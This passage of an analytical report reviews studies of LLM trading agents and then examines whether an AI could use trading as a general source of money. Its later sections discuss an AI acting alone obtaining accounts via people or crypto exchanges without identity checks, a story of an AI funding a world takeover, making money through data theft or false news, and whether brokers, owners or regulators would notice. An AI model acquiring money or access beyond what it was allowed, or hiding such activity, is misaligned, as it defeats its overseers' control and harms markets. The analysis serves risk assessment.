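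Users could set a risk slider from 1 to 5 for each agent, and this setting explained the agent's leverage better than market conditions or its recent results did. In 45% of the turns in which agents opened a position, they first calculated how far the price could move before the exchange would close it. These positions were the same size as the others, but the exchange closed them more often, in 5.8% of cases against 1.2%. Barton and colleagues suspect that agents mostly did this calculation when they were about to make an aggressive bet.

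The agents were also poor at taking profits. About 43% of the positions were up at least 3% at some point in the first day, and half of those ended as losses. Barton and colleagues calculated that an automatic exit at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have added 0.39% per position, but none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable overall.

### Live prices and pretend money

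Universities have mostly tested agents at live prices without placing real orders. The advantage of a live test over a backtest is that the model can't have already read about the outcome. But nobody can repeat a live test under the same market conditions, and the tests so far have lasted only weeks.

Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, gave 21 models the same 15 large American shares to choose from, plus cash, for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. Every model made money, between 1.8% and 6.3%. The results table has no market baseline. The S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the same dates, and 17 of the 21 models gained less than 5%. GPT-4.1 came first with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64, which sounds superb. Over 50 days it gives a t-statistic of

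2.64 × √(50 ÷ 252) ≈ 1.2

and part of even that came from holding shares in a rising market. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a critical review, point out that LiveTradeBench also left out fees and bid-ask spreads.

The same 21 models traded on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens. Seventeen of them lost money, and the worst lost 58%. A model's Sharpe ratio when trading shares was almost unrelated to its Sharpe ratio on Polymarket.

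Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents were just guessing by calculating what their returns would have been if each choice had taken effect some days late. On Polymarket, longer delays reduced returns by about 2%, which suggests that the agents were reacting to something real. In shares, a two-day delay improved returns very slightly, so there is little sign that the agents' timing helped there.

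In *AI-Trader*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran six models in three markets at the end of 2025 and compared them with an index in each. In American technology shares, three models beat the index, and the best, MiniMax-M2, gained 9.6% in five weeks while the index gained 1.9%. None beat the index of large Shanghai companies. In two weeks of falling cryptocurrency prices, all six lost between 12% and 19%, and only DeepSeek lost less than the index.

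MiniMax-M2's impressive lead of nearly eight points over the index could be luck. If its returns had a correlation of 0.8 with the index, then with the volatilities that Fan and colleagues report, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about five points, in either direction, over five weeks. The best of six unskilled agents would often be five points ahead, and occasionally eight.

On 10 October 2025, share prices fell sharply after Donald Trump posted about "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods. In the AI-Trader test, DeepSeek had found the post with its search tool. It cut its technology shares from about 99% of the portfolio to 70% and bought shares in the soft-drink company PepsiCo and an electricity company. Fan and colleagues attribute much of its success to this move. In the LiveTradeBench test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least that day because it was holding a lot of cash.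 But it came second from last over the full 50 days of the test, probably in part because cash earns nothing while shares rise.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, reached a much more favourable conclusion, that agents can "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies", though their results don't support "consistently". They had all 20 combinations of four agent designs and five language models trade two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025.

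| Asset | Return from holding it | Combinations that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin, a drug company | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | 5 of 20 |

Most of the successes came from the one asset that fell, where an agent could win by staying out or selling short. Ten of the 23 successes came from a design that produced the same returns whichever model it used, so they amount to two successes counted five times each. The claim is stronger for returns relative to risk. One combination gained 40.8% on Tesla with smaller swings than holding the share, and its Sharpe ratio was 6.47 against 6.00, but two months of data is too little to tell those figures apart. The formula for returns also leaves out trading costs.

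### Exposure that looks like skill

An agent that keeps half its money in cash will lose less than the market in a bad year and gain less in a good one, whether or not it is good at choosing shares. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark built to separate this effect from skill. It covers January to November 2026, when shares rose, 2022, when they fell, and 2020, when they crashed and recovered. After every fifth trading day, the agent received recent prices, market indicators and news for 56 large American companies. It could hold shares in up to ten of them. Its orders went through at the next morning's prices, with trading costs included.

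Wang ran six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta through these periods, 91 runs in all. For every run he then fitted the daily returns to

return above cash = a + b₁ × market + b₂ × small companies + b₃ × growth companies + b₄ × recent winners + noise

Each b is the agent's exposure to one of these groups of shares, and a is its excess return.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant excess return, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. This alone is weak evidence, because a single year is so noisy that only an excess return of about 14% would have been significant. The average over all the runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. On average, the agents may have lost nothing or a few points a year, but they are unlikely to have had a useful edge. In the median run, the four exposures made up 78%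 of the return, counting gains and losses by absolute size.

The table shows average returns for two of the models in the runs where Wang hid the companies' names. The simple trend-following rule buys shares whose recent average price has risen above their longer-term average.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (six runs per period) | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run per period) | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
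| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna's market exposure (beta) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna's excess return, per year | +3.5% | −3.0% | −8.4% |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 3.7% in 2022, while the market lost 18.6%, mainly because it had little exposure to the market. With a beta of 0.29, it would have lost about 0.29 × 18.6% ≈ 5.4% from that exposure and earned a little on its cash, for a total loss of about 4%. Anyone could have had the same protection by keeping most of their money in the bank. GPT-5.6 Luna also held relatively few growth shares, which fell most that year. After allowing for both factors, its choice of shares reduced its return by about 3%.

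Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best and beat the S&P 500 fund in both 2020 and 2022. It had only one run per period, though, and its success in 2020 came mostly from growth shares. When Wang reran a model over the same period with a different random seed, its return changed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. One run per model is therefore not enough to rank most of them. The same problem affects Alpha Arena and the tests at live prices.

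Another flaw in the 2020 results makes all the strategies look good. Wang's 56 companies are today's largest, so they include companies that grew a lot after 2020. A portfolio with equal amounts of each would have returned 40% in 2020, so an agent choosing from them at random had a large advantage over the S&P 500. Most agents lost that advantage by selling in the crash. On average, they held 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked on 19 February and 14% when it bottomed out on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they held only 42%.

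Wang also tested the agents' individual trades by replacing the company in each with a random one from the same industry, and repeated this 1,000 times. The agents landed at the 54th percentile of these random versions on average, compared with the 50th expected of an unskilled agent. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while four or five would be expected in each group by luck alone. The shares that agents sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days.

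The agents did follow instructions. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain. The share it held in stocks fell by an average of 30 percentage points, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by nine points. None of the rules he tried improved its choice of companies. He also gave three models accounts that let them borrow as much as they owned, and none did. Yet Gemini bet almost 12 times its bankroll in Elm Wealth's game, and the agents in the second DX fleet typically used fivefold leverage. How much risk an agent takes seems to depend more on its set-up than on any settled judgement by the model.

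### News that arrives too early

Some backtests of AI traders show large profits because the simulated trader acts on news before it is published. American exchanges close at 4 p.m. in New York, and companies often announce their results a few minutes later. If a researcher matches news to prices by date alone, a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with that day's closing price, and the simulated trader buys at 4 p.m. on news that came out five minutes later.

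Wang measured the effect with a rule that buys a share for a day when a headline reports better results than expected or a better outlook, and sells short when the news is bad. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When Wang used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. Someone who staked a whole account on one such trade every day would expect to more than double it in a year at the first rate and lose about 15% at the second.

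The 178 headlines that appeared after the close caused the difference. When headlines were matched by date, trades on these 178 earned 1.03% each, together more than the rule's entire profit, so the other 266 trades must have lost money overall. Trades on the same headlines the next morning lost 0.08% each, because other traders had already moved the prices.

The agents did not measurably benefit from the news. All five models that traded regularly preferred companies with good headlines and were good at picking out important headlines, such as those about earnings reports. But returns fell by an average of 0.3 points when Wang removed the headlines, and by 2.2 points when he gave the agents headlines about the wrong companies. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

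A faster agent might do better. In 2026, among the ten companies with the most earnings news, prices moved 0.40% in the direction of the news within about an hour of an earnings headline. Trading in the same direction after that hour would have gained another 0.41% on average by the end of the next day, after costs. With only 143 such headlines, that gain is also compatible with zero, so Wang's data leave open whether an agent that reads earnings news within about an hour could make some profit.

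The code of a backtest can also introduce look-ahead, and Wang built a test for it. He replays an agent's recorded decisions in copies of the market where everything after a certain day is random. If any earlier message to the agent changes, it must have contained information from the future. The test missed 12 of 48 deliberate leaks when it checked fixed days, and caught all 48 when it checked the days on which the agent made decisions.

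### A model's memory of past markets

A language model can use information from the future in a trading simulation, even if every document it receives dates from before the simulated trade. Suppose a researcher simulates trading in 2022 with a model trained on text written up to the end of 2024. That text reported that shares fell in 2022, that energy companies did well and that Facebook's owner, Meta, lost most of its value. The researcher can instruct the model to ignore this information but can't verify that it does.

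Wang tested what models remember by asking them how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving them any data. The table shows the correlation between the models' answers and the actual movements.

| Model | Correlation for 2022 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | −0.09 to 0.54 |
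| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | not given |

After its training data ended, GPT-5.6 Luna's correlation fell to 0.25, which could be luck. For comparison, a correlation of 0.1 would be an excellent edge for a forecaster that had not already seen the outcomes. If such a model used what it remembered, hardly any backtest of it on 2022 data could be taken at face value.

The models in Wang's tests apparently made little use of their memory of past events. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better when it saw the companies' real names than when it saw invented codes. Agents that knew the names and dates earned 1.3 points more, but mainly because they held more shares, and they didn't choose better companies. These results are reassuring about Wang's benchmark, but they don't show that other backtests are reliable, because a different prompt might lead a model to use its memory. Hiding names doesn't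 fully solve the problem, since a model can sometimes recognise an episode from the news itself.

Xu and colleagues checked how 18 well-known studies of LLM trading, most of which report promising returns, dealt with such problems. Memory was relevant to 16 of the studies, of which 11 disclosed nothing about it and none dealt with it fully. No study fully documented when its information became available, how it chose its assets, or its trading costs. Four studies reported separate results for at least two kinds of market according to Xu and colleagues' text, but six did according to their summary table. Of ten studies that used real prices and gave clear dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

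Information from the future can get into a test before any trade takes place. The trading system FinCon could only trade companies with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known at the start which companies would get that much coverage, and companies in the news often have large price movements. *CryptoTrade* justified its choice of coins by their market values in June 2024 but tested them in 2023. By 2024, it was clear which coins had survived and grown. FinMem used the risk setting that had earned the most during the test itself, which is ordinary overfitting.

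Xu and colleagues didn't rerun any of these systems, so they can't say how much the flaws inflated the results. They cite an independent rerun of one of the 18, TradingAgents, on five shares over a year. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after, both ordinary.

Strategies that let a language model time purchases and sales also lost most of their apparent advantage when backtests were extended from short periods and a few well-known companies to two decades and more than 100 shares. They took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. Any memory of those years that remained from training should have helped the models, so the poor results are hard to attribute to the test.

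### Where AI has found an edge

There is some good evidence that AI can extract profitable information from public sources. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether each of many thousands of headlines was good or bad news for a company's shares. The headlines appeared after the model's training data ended, so that data couldn't have included what happened next. ChatGPT's answers predicted the following day's returns, and larger models predicted them better than smaller ones.

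The predictions worked best for small companies and for bad news. Small companies' shares cost more to trade, and profiting from bad news requires selling short, so using much of this edge would be expensive. In a later version of the paper, the Sharpe ratio of a strategy based on the answers, before trading costs, also fell every year, from more than 6 at the end of 2021 to a little over 1 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang attribute this to other traders' growing use of language models, the same crowding that erodes published strategies.

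Wang found a small edge of the same kind in large companies. He had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of each day's headlines. With the headlines correctly timed, the ratings had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. The t-statistic was 2.5, so this was probably not luck. But 82% of the top-rated shares dropped out of the top group every day, and replacing them took so much trading that a cost of just 0.027% per purchase or sale would have eliminated the profit.

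Ed deHaan of Stanford and three co-authors found a much larger effect in *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025). They trained an "AI analyst" on public data, such as company accounts, trading volumes and analysts' forecasts, and let it adjust the holdings of American mutual funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020. The average fund's managers beat their benchmark by about $2.8 million a quarter. The AI's changes would have added about $17 million a quarter, and the AI beat 93% of the managers.

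The results suggest that public data contained a lot of information that fund managers didn't use. But nobody made these trades. In 1990 nobody had the researchers' methods or computing power, and few people could have assembled the data, so a lack of competition may explain much of the profit. The researchers expect that most of the advantage would disappear if every investor used such a tool. An AI's hypothetical profits against the investors of 1990 are therefore a poor guide to what it would earn today, when it has to compete with other AIs.

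Some firms have made large profits with machine learning for years. XTX Markets, a London trading firm that forecasts prices with machine learning, reported a profit of about £1.3 billion for 2024. High-Flyer, the Chinese quant fund whose founder also started DeepSeek, reportedly gained more than 50% on average in 2025, though part of that gain probably came from a strong rise in Chinese shares that year. In 2021 the firm apologised to clients for heavy losses.

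Machine learning works in markets when firms combine it with enough data, speed and capital. These firms train their own models on price records they have collected and cleaned over many years, rather than asking a general-purpose chatbot what to buy. They own thousands of computer chips and trade cheaply enough to profit from tiny pricing errors, as Medallion does. High-Flyer's example also suggests that a good language model isn't automatically good at trading. DeepSeek's models did fairly well in Alpha Arena and the AI-Trader test, but their results don't resemble a successful quant fund's record.

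### Would stronger models do better?

General ability has not predicted trading results well so far. In LiveTradeBench, a model's score on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of only 0.05 with its return in shares and −0.38 with its return on Polymarket. Models built for long reasoning did no better than others, and their returns on Polymarket were more volatile. But all of these returns are so noisy that a modest advantage for stronger models would probably not have shown up in 50 days.

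None of the tests described above included the most capable models of autumn 2026, so how well those models can trade is unknown. Wang's six models were small and mid-sized, and they answered one question a week without search tools.

The closest evidence is a June 2026 test in which Barton and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5, then a leading model, and two versions of Qwen 3.7 the same 416 situations that agents had faced in the second fleet. All three models fell about 2.6% short of the best an agent could have done, and the differences between them were far smaller than the margin of error. When the models had to pick a trade, their picks ranked in the middle of the available options, as random picks would. Claude Fable 5 gave more consistent answers when asked again, but its test cost $204, compared with $8 for the cheaper Qwen model.

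This test replayed old situations, so it can't show what the models would have earned. The situations came from agents that saw the prices of about 100 contracts and little else. If those data contain almost nothing that predicts prices over the next few hours, a strong model will do no better than a mediocre one. A fairer test would let a strong model look for its own information over several months, for example in company filings that few people read, and compare its choices with random ones.

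## Whether an AI could use trading as a general source of money

The argument that trading would make an AI rich has four premises:

1. The AI can get hold of capital, an account, data and a way to place orders.
2. General intelligence gives it an edge, even without specialised data.
3. The edge survives while the account grows to a useful sum.
4. Early mistakes are cheap enough to learn from.

If one of these is false for most AIs, trading isn't a general source of money, though an AI with some particular advantage could still profit from it.

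### Capital, an account, data and execution

An AI that trades on behalf of a person can now get an account easily. In September 2026 the American broker Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to check the market every morning and buy a share under certain conditions. Technically skilled customers could already connect their own agents, and more than 150,000 had opened accounts to do so. The trading platforms eToro, Public and Coinbase allow this too.

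An AI acting alone would find it harder to use trading as a source of money. American brokers must collect the name, date of birth, address and identification number of anyone who opens an account, according to FINRA's *Customer Identification Program Notice*. The AI would need a person or company to open the account, or a market that doesn't require identification, such as some cryptocurrency exchanges. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood holds customers responsible for all of an agent's trades, including those it makes without asking them. Anyone who lends an AI an account therefore has good reason to limit what it can do, and Robinhood lets customers cap how much an agent trades at a time.

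The starting capital can be small, but research costs don't shrink with the account. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, describes a forecast that took a specialised AI five minutes and cost $8. One such forecast every trading day would cost about $2,000 a year, which is 20% of a $10,000 account and all of a $2,000 one. A cheap model can make a trading decision for about 2 cents, as Qwen did in the test by Barton and colleagues, but it does far less research.

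An AI would have worse data and trade more slowly than a professional. Anyone can download company filings and recent prices, but nobody can buy Renaissance's records of how its own orders moved prices. A LessWrong commenter argued that high-speed trading is closed to newcomers because they would have to pay for space beside the exchange and for radio transmitters, and that an AI with the whole business to itself would earn only a billion or two dollars a year. The commenter is right about the cost of entry, but the earnings figure is probably too low, since Aquilina and colleagues put the worldwide value of speed races in shares at about $5 billion a year. A slow AI could design the fast programs and adjust them in the background, as another commenter suggested, but the programs would still need the hardware and would have to compete with the six firms that win most of the races.

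### An edge from intelligence alone

The best evidence for the optimistic side comes from prediction markets. A superforecaster is a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, and several startups now sell AI versions. These are usually general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with software that leads them through a long research process. One founder told Astral Codex Ten's author that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, which is an average gain of more than 5% a day. Another company, FutureSearch, claimed that its portfolio was beating the stock market by 25% with no market exposure.

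Luck probably doesn't explain the Kalshi result, if the founder described it accurately. A trader who makes only fair bets has at most a one in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying her money 57,000-fold, however she places them. If a million customers tried, up to about 17 could succeed, but they would have to stake most of their money repeatedly, whereas AIs like this one spread theirs over hundreds of markets a week. The blog's author believes both companies, though the figures come from the companies themselves and he accepts that FutureSearch's results could be luck.

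These AIs apparently needed no secret information, but they might not do as well trading shares. Many people bet on prediction markets for fun, and a bettor can often put only a few thousand dollars into one market before the mispricing disappears, so large funds have little reason to trade there. Heavily traded shares attract far more professional attention.

The best AIs also seem to be about level with the best human forecasters rather than far ahead. An AI from Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi claim, came third in one season of tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus and was about 40th partway through the next. In a separate finance-only contest, Preseen's AI beat all the humans. Forecasting as well as the best people is enough to win money from amateurs, but it is less useful in a market where such people have already helped to set the price.

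In the tests described earlier, language models showed little or no edge in large companies' shares. Stronger models might do better, and the tests didn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026. However, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance decides much of what happens and people are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten's author generally disagrees with them but says he has found no decisive refutation, and he expects a year or two of results to settle the matter. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, and the same is true of company news, no amount of intelligence would make share prices much more predictable.

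Reading the literature on trading is unlikely to make up for an AI's lack of experience, because its competitors have read the same papers and strategies become much less profitable after they are published.

A better reply is that an AI may combine data that people don't. Someone who follows shipping companies seldom reads chemistry patents as well. An AI can read both and notice that a new coating will cut ships' fuel costs. This is plausible, because the AI analyst that deHaan and his co-authors built found a lot of unused information in public data. How much that information would be worth today depends on how many other traders have a similar tool.

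Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models this. All investors can see the same public record, and each also has a private clue about the asset. Those with more capable AI extract more from the public record. When the signals follow a bell curve, the most that an investor would pay for better analysis works out as

value of better analysis = ln(variance without it ÷ variance with it) ÷ (2 × risk aversion)

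The formula is Grossman and Stiglitz's condition, rearranged to give the highest cost worth paying. Each variance measures how uncertain an investor remains about the payoff after seeing the price and her own clue. Suppose the variance is 100 without the better AI and 80 with it. The logarithm of their ratio is then about 0.22. As other investors adopt the better AI, their trades put some of its conclusions into the price, where an investor without it can learn them. If her variance falls to 88 and the variance with the better AI stays at 80, the logarithm is about 0.10, so the better AI is worth less than half as much to her as before.

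In Shimao's numerical example, the value falls by 56% as advanced AI spreads through the market. In simulated markets where neural networks learned to trade, it fell by 44%. The size of the fall depends on the model's assumptions, but the direction matches the decline in the ChatGPT headline strategy as more traders adopted language models. An AI could therefore keep an edge for a while if it were far ahead of all others, as Mollick imagines, but not if anyone could rent it.

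Shimao contrasts an investor who visits a supplier and finds that orders are unexpectedly strong with one whose AI spots a subtle pattern in published reports. Any rival with a good enough model can find the pattern, but a rival has to visit the supplier to learn about the orders. Better analysis can still make private information somewhat less useful. In a test of only 50 cases, Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data and the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. The newer model changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate, as one would expect if it had already worked out more from the data.

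An AI could also make money by stealing confidential data or by spreading false news to move a price. That would be fraud rather than prediction, so its success wouldn't show that intelligence gives a trader an edge.

### The argument over 2% a day

In a short story on LessWrong, an AI explains to its owner why taking over the world will take 15 years. It expects to earn only a little from the stock market, which it considers fairly efficient, and plans to raise money by writing software, contracts and books. In the comments, a reader objected that a good AI could perhaps make 2% a day by combining many sources of information and anticipating other traders' moves. The story's author agreed that this was plausible with a small account, but thought it would be much harder with a large one. He also said that he didn't believe the story's assumptions and had written it to explore a world in which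 such obstacles were serious.

Another reader explained how opportunities run out. Suppose the AI works out that a drug company's share, now $10, will be worth $20 when the results of a trial come out. Only so many shares are for sale at prices between $10 and $20. Once the AI has bought them all, the price is $20 and buying more would bring no further profit.

The first reader and an ally answered that the AI could then look for another such company. A hedge fund can't quickly double its staff's capacity to think, but an AI can run on twice as many computers and study twice as many companies. Two ten-person hedge funds earn about twice as much as one. On this view, the opportunities run out only when the whole market is about as accurate as the AI, and by then the AI would probably be doing much of the trading.

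With more computing, an AI would find more opportunities, but the later ones would be smaller because it would take the largest pricing errors first. Under the square-root law, the maximum profit from a trade is proportional to the cube of the edge. The table shows this profit for the earlier example of a share with $100 million of daily trading and 2% daily volatility, and how many $8 forecasts it would pay for.

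| Edge | Best expected profit per trade | Number of $8 forecasts this pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,160 | 145 |
| 0.25% | $145 | 18 |
| 0.125% | $18 | 2 |
| 0.0625% | $2 | 0 |

If the AI has to study 50 companies to find one that it can forecast better than the market, an edge of 0.5% is worth searching for but an edge of 0.25% is not. Cheaper computing makes smaller edges worth finding, but the cost of research has to fall eightfold each time the edge halves. Doubling the number of computers would therefore less than double the profit. Similarly, two hedge funds earn twice as much as one only if they find different pricing mistakes.

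A trader whose forecasts were much better than everyone else's could still make a very large total profit, as Jane Street's and Medallion's profits suggest. But a return of 2% a day is implausible, because at that rate $10,000 would grow too large for the American stock market's opportunities within two years. The Kalshi founder reached his limit much sooner. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could do it again starting with $2 million, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were beginning to compete for the rest. Two million dollars would pay for a lot of one agent's computing, but it would make little difference to a laboratory that spends billions.

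### Many copies and neglected assets

Optimists can answer that an AI should look where large funds don't. Thousands of companies are too small for a fund with billions to invest enough in them to affect its returns, and an AI could assign a copy of itself to each.

Suppose that $1 million of a small company's shares change hands every day, the daily volatility is 4% and the bid-ask spread is 1%. A copy that finds a 2% pricing error has a 1% edge after the spread. Its most profitable trade is about $7,000, with an expected profit of about $23. If copies find such errors in 100 companies every day, they would earn about $580,000 a year before research costs. This would be an excellent income for one person, but large errors are unlikely to be that common for long, and a bigger account would not increase the profit.

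Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of failures in LLM trading systems, cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If the errors of any two forecasters have the same correlation,

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

When the correlation between forecasters is about 0.68, ten of them are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters and a thousand to fewer than 1.5, so asking more copies of an AI the same question adds almost nothing.

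Giving each copy a different company helps much more, because a mistake about one company needn't recur with another. But the copies have the same training and may share a weakness, such as too much trust in optimistic managers. If this gives their errors a correlation of only 0.02, a thousand bets carry about as much risk as 48 independent ones. An AI that treated the thousand bets as independent would greatly underestimate its risk and would probably borrow too much.

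*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* also cites a simulated market in which AI traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced assets together, and the more capable models behaved more alike. A possible reason, described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), is that larger models converge on similar internal representations of the world. If so, even traders who use models from different companies would often compete for the same opportunities, and the crowding that Dou and colleagues describe would get worse as models improve. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, adds that such traders could sell together, for example when a price falls to a level at which they have all placed automatic sell orders.

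### Learning from early mistakes

An AI that starts with $2,000 and no borrowed money can lose at most $2,000. It can also practise on paper, with pretend money at real prices, and lose nothing. So early mistakes can be cheap, but it is much less clear how much the AI would learn from them.

Paper trading easily leaves out adverse selection. The dealer who quoted $99 and $101 lost $100 on 100 customers because some of them knew what the share was worth. A simulation that lets him trade with everyone and values each share at the $100 midpoint would show him earning $1 per customer, or $100 in total. An AI that practised this way would wrongly conclude that it could make money as a dealer.

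Trading with a small account teaches little about price impact. In the earlier example, price impact was negligible on a $10,000 order but used up two-thirds of the trader's edge on a $694,000 order. Results from $10,000 orders would give her little idea of how to trade at the larger size, or of how her own orders would change the prices she was trying to forecast.

What an AI learns in one market may also not apply in another. In a model by Dou and colleagues, an AI's skill depends on the sophistication of the human traders whose prices it learns from. An AI that practised against amateurs in memecoins might therefore do badly against professional bond traders.

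Feedback from real trading is so slow that an edge can fade before the trader has confirmed it exists. Even a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 may need about two years to confirm it, and the ChatGPT headline strategy lost most of its Sharpe ratio in roughly that time.

Some trading mistakes show up much sooner than others. An AI that compares its own records with its broker's can catch a duplicated order within seconds, whereas poor choices of shares can look like bad luck for years. AIs probably have an advantage over people in checking their own software, because they can do it constantly without getting bored. To find other gaps in their knowledge, they still have to wait for new evidence from the market.

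### What ignorance costs different traders

The cost of ignorance depends more on how a trader uses her money than on how little she knows. For small costs,

yearly loss ÷ her own money ≈ leverage × round trips per year × cost per round trip

The cost per round trip includes the spread and the average loss to better-informed traders. With fivefold leverage and one round trip a week, a 0.2% spread would cost a trader about half her money in a year. The formula leaves out forced sales, which matter most to traders who borrow heavily.

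The table applies the report's earlier examples to traders who each have $10,000.

| Trader | What the trader doesn't know | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passive holder of an index fund | What any company is worth | About $20, once |
| Frequent small trader, one round trip a day | Which way prices will move | About $3,900 a year in spreads |
| Dealer whose quotes are too close together | How many customers are better informed | $100 for every $10,000 of shares traded |
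| Quant fund with leverage of 8 to 1, August 2007 | How much similar funds will have to sell | $2,700 in three days |

The passive holder knows the least about companies and loses the least. The fund's managers probably know the most, and their loss has little to do with the companies they hold. The dealer could protect himself by widening his quotes, but he would lose customers to competitors who can judge the risk better. The frequent trader could stop trading at any time and would be better off at once.

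An AI can choose which of these traders to be. If it recognises that it has no edge, it can hold an index fund, though a small account would then take decades to become large. Trading like one of the other three may grow the account faster, but only if the AI has knowledge or equipment that a passive holder doesn't need.

### Whether anyone would notice

Most amateur day traders lose money, so an AI losing money in a small account would not surprise a broker or a regulator. Even the owner might be slow to notice. The Decoder reports that Robinhood notifies customers of every trade an agent makes, but according to Roberts, agents were transacting on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day by late September 2026. Spread over 150,000 accounts, that would be about 200 a day each, though some of the activity may not be trades. Few people would read that many notifications. Robinhood warns that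 strategies run by AI can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

Failures rarely become public unless someone publishes results for a whole group of accounts, as Barton and colleagues did. Someone whose AI lost its first $35 has less reason to talk about it at a conference than a founder who has made $2 million. Even true stories of AIs getting rich are therefore a poor guide to how often it happens.

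Steady large gains would be much easier to notice. A dealer who keeps records can see that prices tend to rise after a certain customer buys. If she is right 55% of the time and makes 100 independent trades a day, the dealer can expect to reach a t-statistic of 2 within four days, as soon as she could. He can then offer her worse prices or refuse to trade with her. She could spread her orders over many firms, but on an exchange her buying would still move the price.

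Traders may also be legally required to report large positions, as *Agentic Trading* points out. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares generally has to disclose it. A profitable account also produces tax records and statements that its bank and broker can read.

This makes it harder for a laboratory to trade in secret, which Mollick expects the first one with a superhuman AI to do. If it made $10 billion a year, about half of Jane Street's net trading revenue in 2024, much of that would come from other trading firms, which employ people to find out why their profits are falling. The laboratory might hide its profits for some months, especially if it traded in many markets. It could probably hide its method for much longer. Renaissance has kept its method secret for decades, although its competitors have long known that its Medallion fund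 makes a great deal of money.
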